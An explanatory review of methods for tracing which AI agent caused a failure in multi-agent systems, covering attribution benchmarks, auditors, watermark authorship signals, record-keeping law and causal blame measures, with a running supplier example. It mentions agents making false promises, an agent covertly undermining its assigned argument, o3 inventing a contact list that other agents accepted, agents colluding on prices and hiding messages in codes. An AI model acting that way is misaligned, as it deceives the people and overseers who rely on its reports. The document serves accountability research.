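| Whole log, Guo and colleagues | Jev | 50.0% | 24.1% | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, Guo and colleagues | Jev | 58.6% | 31.0% | 66.7% | 54.0% |

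Changing the model alone made a large difference. Jev found half of the decisive steps in the short logs just by reading the whole log, the same share that EMFA found using five stages with GPT-4o. BLADE's checks raised Jev's result by four points, or about five logs. The differences on the long logs are also small in absolute terms. EMFA beat the best earlier method it was compared with by two logs out of 58.

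BLADE's checks did help across a larger collection of 1,228 failed runs. Averaged over five sets, BLADE found 57.6% of the decisive steps, compared with 52.0% for Jev reading the whole log. But many of those runs contained faults planted by researchers, which seem much easier to find. In Magentic-One runs, BLADE found 80.9% of the decisive steps when the faults were planted and 31.0% when the failures were natural. Leftover records also identified the step altered to plant the fault in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, so Guo and colleagues removed such records before testing.

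In natural failures, a breach finding is weak evidence of responsibility. In Who&When, only 11.9% of steps with a breach finding were decisive, compared with 5.2% of steps without one. If BLADE found that Planner had accepted an unverified promise, Planner would deserve a closer look, but the decisive step would still very likely be a different one.

Another approach removes most of the log before a model reads it. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that learns what steps look like in successful runs. It keeps the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, together with the steps immediately around them. With an attribution method called CORRECT and the model Qwen3.5-plus, its step-level accuracy was 31.0% on the long logs and 58.7% on the short ones. EMFA's comparison leaves out CORRECT, which scored 51.6%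 on the short logs even without the filter. This kind of filter can easily discard a false promise, because "I will deliver by Thursday" is an ordinary thing for a supplier to write.

Specially trained models can score higher still. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports correctly identifying 81.0% of responsible agents and 63.3% of responsible steps, but on a different benchmark, TracerTraj, so the table above leaves those scores out.

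### When experts disagree about the step

All these scores are calculated as if each failure had one right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step that had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%.

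Many disagreements came from different ideas about how the agents should have approached the task. One expert might expect them to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. In the supplier example, people could disagree about whether a careful Assembler would keep its backup order until it saw a haulier's booking.

In and colleagues kept all three opinions and ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. They asked language models for several answers per run and scored the resulting rankings from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 on short runs, compared with 0.31. Combining answers from GPT and Claude models raised the score on long runs to about 0.50.

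They conclude that language models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer, but this overstates the benchmarks' role. A score of 0.44 still leaves many of the experts' main suspects too low in the ranking, and Jev did far better than GPT-4o on the original single-answer labels. The experts also had no shared rule for choosing a decisive step, which probably increased their disagreement. TraceElephant's annotators had a rule, and their agreement on the step before any discussion was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

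In a dispute over a promise, an investigator should state the rule for assigning fault before naming a culprit. If two investigators use the same rule and still disagree, reporting both answers is more honest than forcing a choice.

### Auditors that repeat an accusation

An auditor often receives the agents' own reports instead of a full trace. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how much this matters in a simulated supply chain of six companies, from raw materials to the shop. Each company's agent saw only its own information and filed a report. In the faulty runs, one of the first five companies introduced a defect, either a figure that contradicted the record or a missing document. An agent that noticed something wrong could name the step it suspected. A separate model then read all the reports and decided where the defect had started.

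When none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor almost always repeated one of their wrong answers. Arslan then deleted only the "suspected origin" line from the reports. The table shows how often the auditor found the right step when the companies' agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Agents' suspicions | Reports with the suspicion | Reports without it | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
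| Did not include the right step | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| Included the right step | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |

A random guess among the five companies would have been right 20% of the time, so the auditor in the first row did worse with the reports than it would have by guessing. Stronger auditors had the same problem. GPT-5 found the right step in 5.0% of cases when it was shown the wrong suspicions, and in 28.1% when they were deleted.

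Deleting the suspicions also removes useful information when they are right. If *w* is the share of cases in which the agents' suspicions are wrong, deletion helps on average when

41.2 × *w* > 14.7 × (1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above about 26%. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, their suspicions missed the right step in about 27% of cases and the break-even point was about 25%, so deletion made almost no difference overall. In a second simulation, of a software supply chain, deletion had larger benefits and no clear cost.

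The auditor also accused innocent companies in 34.4% or 62.6% of the defect-free runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, depending on the agents' model. It accused nobody in 7,996 defect-free runs where no agent had raised an alarm. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor almost never starts an accusation on its own. But those runs had no defect to find, so they can't show whether the auditor would have caught one that no agent had reported.

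If Planner blames Assembler in its report for cancelling too early, an auditor may simply adopt that view. The auditor should first read the signed messages and the stock record, reach its own conclusion, and only then read the agents' accounts of who was at fault.

### Agents as their own investigators

The agents in a failed run know things that an outside reader may miss. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, had them investigate their own failures. In the full procedure, each agent reviews its own conduct and reports anything suspicious, reads the other agents' reports, questions them and votes privately on who was responsible. An agent's vote has the weight

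0.25 + ½ × (1 − *d*/*N*),

where *N* is the number of possible culprits and *d* is the number of entries in which its vote differs from a vote against itself alone. With four possible culprits, a confession counts 0.75 and an accusation against one other agent counts 0.5.

Agents did best when they skipped most of the discussion, reviewing their own conduct and then voting without seeing anyone else's report. This beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and test. Sharing the reports before the vote could make it much less accurate. In a simulated trading firm with twelve agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agents identified the culprit in about 85% of cases when they voted independently, but in only 36% when they had read one another's reports. Letting them question one another raised this only to 67%.

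One agent's feed in the trading data contained a harmless oddity, financial results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned this in their reports. After reading the reports, many agents added that agent to their votes alongside the real culprit, and the group often convicted the wrong agent. As in Arslan's experiment, seeing others' suspicions made the investigators less accurate, so an investigator should collect every agent's account before sharing any of them.

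POIROT is poorly suited to tracing a deliberate lie. In the closest test, an agent assigned to argue for an investment pretended to do so while undermining the case for it. The full procedure identified that agent in only 3 of 51 runs. A dishonest Supplier would also have a vote, and nothing would stop it from accusing Planner.

### Broken promises and messages nobody sent

None of these benchmarks centres on agents that break promises to one another. Who&When and TraceElephant mostly contain failures to answer a question or fix software. The failed coding runs that Khatua and colleagues read included some broken promises, but too few to show how reliably a program would find them. An investigator can't assume that a method with 50% accuracy on short question-answering logs would do as well on the trace of Supplier's week.

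A more basic problem is that an omission may have no step in the trace. Suppose Supplier owed notice by 17:00 on Tuesday but sent none after the sale. In both Who&When and TraceElephant, a culprit is an agent that acts at a recorded step, and Supplier did nothing at 17:00. An annotator could blame the sale, Supplier's last recorded action, but selling the parts and failing to mention it are different faults. Checker's omission can be assigned to a step only because Checker ran on Wednesday and the trace recorded its turn. If Checker had never started, its omission would have no step either.

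Arslan could label missing documents because each company's document had a fixed place in the chain. Even then, the agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first company for 95% of the missing documents they reported, wherever the gap was.

Operators could record omissions in the trace by having software write an entry whenever an agent misses a deadline, such as "17:00 Tuesday: no notice from Supplier". Attribution methods could then examine that entry as a step and connect it with an agent. This would work only for duties that somebody had written down with a deadline. If nobody had told Planner to ask for proof before passing on the promise, its failure to ask would still leave no entry.

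## Tracing when records are missing or divided between organisations

No method for searching a trace works if the trace is missing. Suppose the operators delete their agents' messages after a day, and nobody investigates the idle line until the following week. The investigator can still learn from schedules and cancelled orders which agents were counting on the parts. The investigator also knows which agents could write to one another, but not who told whom.

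### Guessing the source from who believed it

Researchers have studied the same problem for rumours and computer viruses. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, give each possible source a score that they call rumour centrality. It is the number of different orders in which the rumour could have reached everyone who now has it, starting from that source. In a network without loops, the score of source *v* is

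*R*(*v*) = *N*! / ∏*ᵤ* *Tᵤ*(*v*),

where *N* is the number of agents that have the rumour. *Tᵤ*(*v*) counts agent *u* and all the agents that could have heard the rumour only through *u* if *v* had started it.

Suppose Planner exchanges messages with Supplier, Checker and Assembler, while Retailer exchanges messages only with Assembler. All five believe that the parts are coming. If Supplier started this belief, Planner must have heard next. The news could then have reached the other three in three possible orders, since Assembler must have heard before Retailer. The formula gives the same count, 5! / (5 × 4 × 2 × 1 × 1) = 3.

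| Possible source | Calculation | Score | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 120 / (5 × 2) | 12 | 43% |
| Assembler | 120 / (5 × 3) | 8 | 29% |
| Supplier | 120 / (5 × 4 × 2) | 3 | 11% |
| Checker | 120 / (5 × 4 × 2) | 3 | 11% |
| Retailer | 120 / (5 × 4 × 3) | 2 | 7% |

The method would identify Planner as the agent at fault, although Planner only passed the promise on. This is because the method tends to select agents in the middle of the network, and a supplier is usually at the edge.

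Even when all its assumptions hold, the method is wrong more often than right on large, regular networks. Shah and Zaman analysed trees in which every agent has the same number of contacts. With two contacts each, the network is a line, and the best guess is the middle of the stretch that has heard the rumour. The chance that this is the true source falls towards zero as the rumour spreads, because the rumour rarely travels equally far in both directions. With three contacts each, the chance settles at 1/4. Shah and Zaman (2011) showed in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* that it approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 30.7%, as the number of contacts grows. The chance can't exceed one half on these trees once a second agent has the rumour, because the network then looks the same from either of the two.

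The method is better at narrowing the search. When each agent has three contacts, the formula in the 2011 paper gives a probability of *k*/2*ᵏ*⁺¹ that the method picks the *k*th agent to hear the rumour, so it picks one of the first four about 81% of the time. Investigators can also combine evidence from several rumours. The survey *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025) cites a result that this can greatly improve detection when the rumours share a source, as they might if Supplier had broken several promises.

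Several of the basic model's assumptions fail for language-model agents. It assumes that random delays follow the same distribution on every link, but Planner might forward a message within a second while Checker runs once a day. It also assumes that no agent drops the rumour and that the network has no loops. If all five agents share one chat, they all get the same score and the investigator can only guess.

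The rumour also has to travel from agent to agent, but agents can come to share a belief in other ways. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list. To trace that belief, an investigator would have to include the file in the network.

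The least realistic assumption is that every agent is equally likely to be the source. Only Supplier could have known what it would deliver. If that makes it ten times as likely as each of the others to have started the news, the probability that it was the source rises from 11% to 55%, above Planner's. A message's subject can therefore be better evidence of its source than the shape of the network.

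### Authorship signals in generated text

Sometimes the logs are gone but a document the agents wrote together survives. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each agent's words as it writes them. Each agent has a secret key that, together with the preceding tokens, determines which tokens its model becomes slightly more likely to pick next. The marking made no significant difference to accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

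An auditor with a register of all the keys can then work out who wrote what. For each agent *a*, the auditor calculates

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) ∑*ⱼ* *xⱼ*(*a*),

where *xⱼ*(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits the agent's key, and the sum covers *w* tokens starting at position *t*. The true author's key gives a positive average, and the other keys give averages near zero. A change in the leading key suggests that another agent's text has begun.

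In teams of four to six agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The best method without a signal reached 73% to 77%. Two older watermarking methods reached 74% to 84% when each agent had its own key, so much of the benefit comes from having any signal at all.

Nian and colleagues also altered the text from a chain of four agents.

| Alteration | Relative change in token accuracy |
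|---|---|
| Cutting off a quarter of the text | −0.6% |
| Translating it into French and back | −2.4% |
| Translating it into Chinese and back | −5.3% |
| Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text | −5.6% |

The losses could be larger in practice, because the auditor in these tests knew where each agent's text began and ended. The researchers did not test paraphrasing by another model, but they acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erodes the signal. Reid and colleagues suggest paraphrasing messages between agents to stop them from communicating in hidden codes, but this could also remove the authorship signal.

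Knowing who wrote the text doesn't necessarily reveal who caused a failure. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from logs in the Who&When benchmark and asked a model to find the agent at fault from the whole log. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 4%, and using the signals raised it to only 24%. Picking an agent at random is right 29% of the time on the short logs that the test mainly used.

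The method works better on long reports than on promises, because the auditor averages over 64 tokens and a promise such as "I will deliver 400 parts by Thursday" has about ten. If Planner rewrites Supplier's promise in its own words, the new text carries Planner's signal, so the auditor can identify Planner as the writer but can't trace the promise to Supplier. The register also creates a risk of forgery, because anyone who holds Supplier's key could generate text that appears to come from Supplier. A digital signature avoids this because the key that checks a signature can't create one. Nian and colleagues assume that agents cooperate, and they leave forgery out of scope.

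### When the agents belong to different companies

Often the records exist, but no single party has them all. Supplier's company has the record of Tuesday's sale, Planner's has the promise, and Assembler's has the cancelled order. In such cases, Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which means finding the agent that caused the outcome, from principal attribution, which means finding the person or organisation that authorised the agent's action.

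An investigator can answer either question without the other. Suppose a marketplace runs one sales agent for thirty small manufacturers, and its log doesn't record which manufacturer each promise was for. Assembler could prove that the sales agent broke its promise and still not know which manufacturer to hold to it. Shared accounts cause the same problem, and so do identity systems that don't link each agent to an accountable owner. Reid and colleagues say that existing technology can close these gaps within a single organisation.

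Causal attribution can fail because the records are incomplete. It can also fail when each company has kept a perfect log but their entries can't be matched, for instance if Supplier filed the promise as number 71 and Planner filed it as order 5520. Reid and colleagues recommend that the companies share an identity system and a tamper-evident log, and that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature stops a company from later disowning the record, even if the record is false.

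Complete records may still leave the decisive step unclear. A program usually missed that step even in TraceElephant's full traces, so Reid and colleagues seem too optimistic in treating this as a matter of better record-keeping. The companies also need to agree in advance on a rule for assigning fault, because they can't determine which rule to use from better logs.

In other cases, no single step is decisive. Suppose twenty factories use the same backup firm, and each cancels a small order because its own supplier has promised parts. Together, the cancellations lead the firm to close for the week. Then a fire destroys Supplier's stock, and Assembler has nowhere to reorder. Each cancellation was reasonable, and none would have closed the firm by itself. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that the failure can be attributed only to the agents as a group. They propose making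 particular people or roles accountable beforehand, so that somebody has to answer for the failure even when no agent was at fault.

Tracing fault depends on knowing who each agent belongs to. On the open internet, no authority can require every agent to have a verified identity, so a Supplier that breaks its promise can come back under another name. Websites faced a similar problem with security certificates until Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. Reid and colleagues note that agents have no equivalent service.

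### Who has to keep records

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the regulation postponed the sections on high-risk systems, which include the logging duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The news site ComplexDiscovery reports that the date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

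Even then, the Act may not help Assembler. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so an agent that sells machine parts would probably fall outside it. Authorities will be able to demand logs from the provider of a high-risk system, but the logging rules give no such right to a company that has lost money. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, but an idle production line is unlikely to count.

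The amendment left the rules for general-purpose models in place. Those rules require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but this duty falls on the company that made Supplier's model rather than on Supplier's operator.

### Missing records in court

If nobody kept a record of what the agents sent each other, Assembler's company is likely to suffer most, because it normally has to prove its case. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan, then a law student, argues that a claimant without such records would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm. A court would also have no evidence for dividing the blame. An operator that logs very little could therefore end up better off than one that logs everything.

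Existing rules on lost evidence only partly correct this. An American federal court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party had a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so and intended to deprive the other side of them. The presumption would probably not apply to records deleted routinely before anyone expected a dispute, or to records that never existed.

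The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is stricter. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence. But only individuals can claim under it, so Assembler's company could not.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Supplier's operator could still argue that another company's agent caused the loss, and Anita Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle how to decide which of several companies is liable. She proposes a legal duty to record every handoff, including which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. One of her options for allocating liability is to presume that the developer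 of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer can show otherwise.

In the example, that presumption would probably fall on Planner's developer. It would give the developer a strong reason to make Planner save Supplier's signed promise, but it could be unfair if Supplier had refused to sign anything. Without waiting for legislation, companies could agree by contract that a company unable to produce its records of a disputed promise must accept the other side's version, unless it had promptly reported them lost.

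### Central logs, privacy and trade secrets

A central log would avoid many of these problems. If one trusted party recorded every message between the companies' agents, an investigator would have a single set of identifiers and times, and nobody could withhold a record after a dispute began.

The same log would reveal much that is unrelated to the dispute, possibly including prices, customers' names, personal data and instructions such as the lowest offer an agent may accept. A rival or hacker who gained access could use this information. Sharing it could also harm competition. Reid and colleagues warn that pricing agents can learn to keep prices high just by watching one another. Nian and colleagues cite privacy risks and compliance rules as reasons companies redact or withhold detailed logs.

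As a compromise, each company can keep its own records and lodge only their fingerprints with an outside party. The company should add a random number to each record first, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short message such as "400 parts by Thursday" and check the guess against the fingerprint. This arrangement shows whether a company has altered a record, but a contract or a court still has to make the company hand it over.

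Some of the most useful evidence will also concern somebody outside the dispute. To prove that Supplier sold the promised parts on Tuesday, Assembler needs a record of another customer's purchase, which that customer may have good reason to keep private. A neutral investigator could inspect the record and confirm only that Supplier sold the same lot after promising it to Planner, without revealing the buyer or the price.

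## Dividing responsibility between the agent that declared and those that relied

Even with complete records, the companies can disagree about how much responsibility each agent should bear. Programs that search a trace usually identify one agent as being at fault, whereas methods from research on causation can score Supplier, Planner, Assembler and Checker separately. Those scores can mislead unless the investigator also knows what each agent was supposed to do.

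### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when something else would have caused the same outcome. Suppose another firm, Rival, would have made the same false promise on Tuesday if the order had still been open. Without Supplier's promise, Assembler would have kept its backup order for one more day and then cancelled it because of Rival's promise. The line would have stood idle either way, so under the but-for test, Supplier's promise did not cause the stoppage.

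Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a test that handles such cases. The investigator lists the relevant events as variables and writes an equation for how each depends on the others. A set of events *X* is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set *W* of other variables, which may be empty, changing *X* while holding *W* at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
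3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

Rival never sent its promise, so the investigator may hold that fact fixed. If Supplier had not sent its promise either, the backup order would have stayed in place and the line would have run. Supplier's promise is therefore an actual cause.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, turns this yes-or-no answer into a number. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that act alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive and scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote scores 1/6. Researchers who use Halpern's modified test often write the degree as 1/(|*X*| + |*W*|), where |*X*| is the number of events in the smallest cause and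 |*W*| is the number of events the investigator holds fixed. This formula also gives each winning vote a score of 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election.

In the supplier example, assume that Assembler would have reordered in time if Checker had warned it. The line would then have kept running if Supplier had refused the order, Planner had not passed on the news, Assembler had kept its backup, or Checker had spoken up. Each agent therefore scores 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1 because they measure how decisive each act was, and here they are no basis for treating the agents differently.

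### Two false promises and one buyer

The scores do differ in a variant with two suppliers, though in an awkward way. Leave out Planner and Checker, and suppose that North and South each falsely promise Assembler 400 parts. Either promise would be enough to make Assembler cancel its backup order, and neither supplier delivers. With *N* and *S* for the two promises and *A* for Assembler's decision to act on a promise by cancelling,

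idle line = *A* ∧ (*N* ∨ *S*).

If Assembler had not cancelled, the line would have run, so Assembler scores 1. Removing only North's promise or only South's would not have prevented the stoppage, because the other promise would still have led Assembler to cancel. Removing both would have prevented it, so the two promises form one joint cause and each scores 1/2.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a single unit of blame among the agents. To calculate them, the investigator adds the acts one at a time in every possible order and, in each order, assigns the whole loss to the act that completes the conditions for it.

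| Order | Act that completes the conditions |
|---|---|
| North, South, Assembler | Assembler |
| South, North, Assembler | Assembler |
| North, Assembler, South | Assembler |
| South, Assembler, North | Assembler |
| Assembler, North, South | North |
| Assembler, South, North | South |

Assembler completes the conditions in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. North and South get 1/6 each. Assembler gets the largest share, despite being the deceived party, because its cancellation was necessary, whereas either false promise would have been enough without the other. Neither method accounts for who deceived whom.

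This problem gets worse as more suppliers lie. With *n* suppliers in the same position, Assembler's Shapley share is *n*/(*n* + 1), and each supplier's is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). A single liar would share the blame equally with Assembler. If nine suppliers lied, Assembler would get 90% of the blame and each supplier about 1%. A supplier could therefore reduce its own share by getting others to lie too.

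The answer also depends on which act the investigator examines. The figures above are for making the promises. For failing to deliver, each supplier scores 1, because a delivery from either would have kept the line running, and the Shapley shares are 1/3 for each of the three agents. As in a search of the trace, the right act to examine depends on whether the supplier meant its promise.

Adding detail to the model can also change the result. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. In a simple model, the two are parts of one joint cause. If the model has separate variables for a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone and by both, the lightning and the match are each a cause. Halpern considers this a strength, since the extra variables show that the investigator cares how the fire started, but concedes that no argument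 can prove one definition of cause right. In a commercial dispute, each side would probably propose the variables that favored it, so the companies should agree on them before anyone calculates a score.

### When reliance is reasonable

Neither score accounts for what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks every rifle is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a blame of 1/10.

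Suppose suppliers like North keep nine promises out of ten. If Assembler cancels its backup because of one such promise, its degree of blame is 0.1. If it relies on promises from two suppliers that fail independently, its degree of blame is 0.01. South's promise therefore gave Assembler a better reason to cancel, but also raised Assembler's Shapley share from 1/2 to 2/3.

If North lied but thought South had a 90% chance of delivering, North's degree of blame is oddly low, at 0.05, because North saw only a 10% chance of a stoppage for which it would have been half responsible. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out, so the measure reflects how much harm North expected, not its dishonesty.

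They also allow an investigator to assess blame using what an agent should have known. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The blame is zero given what the doctor believed, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. Suppose a careful Assembler would have asked North for a haulier's booking, and the lack of one would have raised the chance of non-delivery to 80%. Assembler's blame for cancelling would then be 0.8 instead of 0.1, but only if it had a duty to ask.

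Psychological theories of blame also treat duties as important. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which builds on those theories, treats causation as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. People also consider whether the agent foresaw the harm and, especially when the harm was unintended, whether the agent had a duty to prevent it.

Under the American law of misrepresentation, the recipient's duty to check depends on whether the speaker lied or was careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* allows the recipient of a deliberate lie to rely on it without investigating, unless they know it is false or its falsity is obvious. If the lie concerns the speaker's intention, the recipient must also have reason to believe that the speaker will carry it out. But if the speaker was only careless, a recipient who was careless in relying on the statement cannot recover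 the loss. If North's declaration was false because of a faulty stock count, North might be able to defend itself by arguing that Assembler should have asked for a booking number, but it could not use that defense if it had lied.

The Restatement also covers lies that reach the victim second-hand, if the speaker intended or had reason to expect the message to be passed on and to influence the victim in that kind of transaction. This could make Supplier's operator liable to Assembler's company even though the two agents never exchanged a message. However, these rules favour the victim most when somebody can prove a lie, which is hard with an AI agent. The companies can avoid depending on that proof by agreeing beforehand what each agent must check.

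Duties also help distinguish an agent that relayed a falsehood from the one that created it. If Planner had a duty to forward promises unaltered and did so, it met that duty, even though its message was a necessary cause of the stoppage. But if it also had a duty to ask for proof first, forwarding the promise accurately would not excuse its failure to ask.

### Scores that reward the wrong behaviour

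Agents act repeatedly and react to one another, which creates more ways to distort the scores. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) studied this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using a standard model in which agents make a series of decisions, each seeing only part of the situation. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and succeeds at the first. The assassin's degree of responsibility is 1 if they had planned only one attempt, but 1/2 if they would have used the second chance had the first not succeeded, because the investigator then has to hold the absence of a second attempt fixed, which adds an event to the count.

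Supplier could halve its score in the same way, by planning to make its false promise on Tuesday if it had not made it on Monday. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by excluding the agent's own acts from the count of events held fixed. The assassin's count then drops from two to one, and the score returns to 1.

In another of their examples, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and the assassin watches and poisons the other drink. If the bodyguard protects the water, Halpern's test holds the poisoned wine fixed, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death, although the assassin would have adapted to either choice. A Checker with time to inspect only the stock or only the haulier's booking could be blamed just as unfairly if Supplier saw its choice and falsified the other record. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a revised definition under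 which the bodyguard's choice is not a cause.

To see how much such problems matter, they analysed 250 games of a card game played by two teams of two. In the 12-action version, Halpern's test wrongly classed at least two actions as causes, by their own definition, in half of the games. The largest combined change in the players' scores from correcting these errors was between 0.5 and 1.12, depending on the scoring method.

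Some rules for dividing blame also give agents poor incentives to perform well. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), by the same three researchers, shows that Shapley values have this problem and that the Banzhaf index can blame agents too much. The Banzhaf index averages an act's effect over every combination of the other acts instead of every order. It assigns North, South and Assembler 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 of the loss, which adds up to more than the whole. The paper proposes a rule that avoids both problems but blames agents too little.

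Exact scores can also take too long to compute. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a search method that approximates them with a fixed amount of computation and almost always outperformed simpler searches. But if the investigator does not know the chance events behind a run, such as why the steel was late, even unlimited computation may not recover the right scores.

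### How Audita reaches a verdict

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signed records, causal scores and duties in one system for auditing groups of AI agents and the machines they control. Every message contains its author's name, its content, references to the messages its author is acting on, the effect the author commits to bringing about, and a signature. In the supplier example, Planner's message would cite Supplier's promise, and Assembler's cancellation would cite Planner's message. A recorder seals each batch of messages with a Merkle root, so anyone can detect a later deletion.

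After something goes wrong, an operator states the outcome to be explained, such as an idle line at 17:00 on Thursday. Audita follows the citations back from that outcome and adds the duties that were in force. It represents an omission, such as Checker's missing warning, as a variable of its own, so the causal test can handle it like any other act. The audit then has four stages:

1. **Gate.** Audita keeps a message as a possible cause only if its intended effect came about and contributed to the outcome. This removes, for instance, a dangerous command that a supervisor stopped in time.
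2. **Grading.** It applies Halpern's modified test to the remaining acts and omissions. Each agent receives the highest degree of responsibility that any of its own reaches, so an agent can't lower its score by splitting one message into several.
3. **Replay.** It reruns the events with each suspected cause changed. If the risk of the outcome does not fall by a set margin, Audita does not report that cause.
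4. **Verdict.** For each agent, it reports which duties applied, whether the agent broke them and how far it caused the outcome, along with the harm that resulted. Lawyers use the same four elements, duty, breach, causation and harm, to decide negligence claims.

An agent is culpable only if it broke a duty and also helped to cause the outcome. For the supplier example, the verdict might be:

| Agent | Duty agreed beforehand | Kept? | Degree | Finding |
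|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Deliver, or give notice by 17:00 on Tuesday | No | 1 | Culpable |
| Planner | Forward the promise unaltered | Yes | 1 | Involved as a relay |
| Assembler | None before cancelling | – | 1 | Involved |
| Checker | Warn Assembler on Wednesday if nothing has left | No | 1 | Culpable |

The gate does not suit false promises, which do harm because their stated effect never happens. Du and Chen designed it for commands, which do harm by taking effect. Supplier promised 400 parts in the loading bay, and they never arrived. Applied literally, the gate would remove that promise and clear Supplier of having caused the stoppage. The companies could avoid this by registering each promise as a duty to deliver, so that Audita would examine the non-delivery as an omission. In the two-supplier variant, North and South would then score 1 each rather than 1/2.

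The verdict depends heavily on the choice of duties. If Assembler had agreed to see a booking number before cancelling, it would be culpable too, although the causal facts would be the same. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. They say a verdict should always state the duties it is based on, and should inform but not replace a court's decision about who pays.

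### Testing Audita

Du and Chen ran two kinds of test. In one, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked together on school mathematics problems, and the researchers planted some of the faults. The other used CulpaBench, their collection of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. The table shows each method's error, the total difference between the scores it gave the agents and the correct ones.

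| Method | Mathematics teams | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one act at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 | – |

Much of Audita's advantage over the language model on the mathematics problems came from taking duties into account. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both responsible, because the aggregator broke a duty that would have prevented the harm. The language model named only one culprit, so its answer in those cases could not be fully correct. Audita did slightly better when it was not given the correct answers to the problems, because it then had no basis for blaming a solver that had followed its duties but made an honest mistake.

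These comparisons favour Audita, since Du and Chen calculated the correct scores from the same definitions of responsibility and duty that Audita uses. They wrote a separate program to calculate the scores for the simulated accidents, so the zero error is good evidence that Audita applies those definitions correctly, but not that the definitions divide blame fairly. The language model in the table, Qwen2.5-72B, was also old. When the mathematics teams ran on a much smaller model, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

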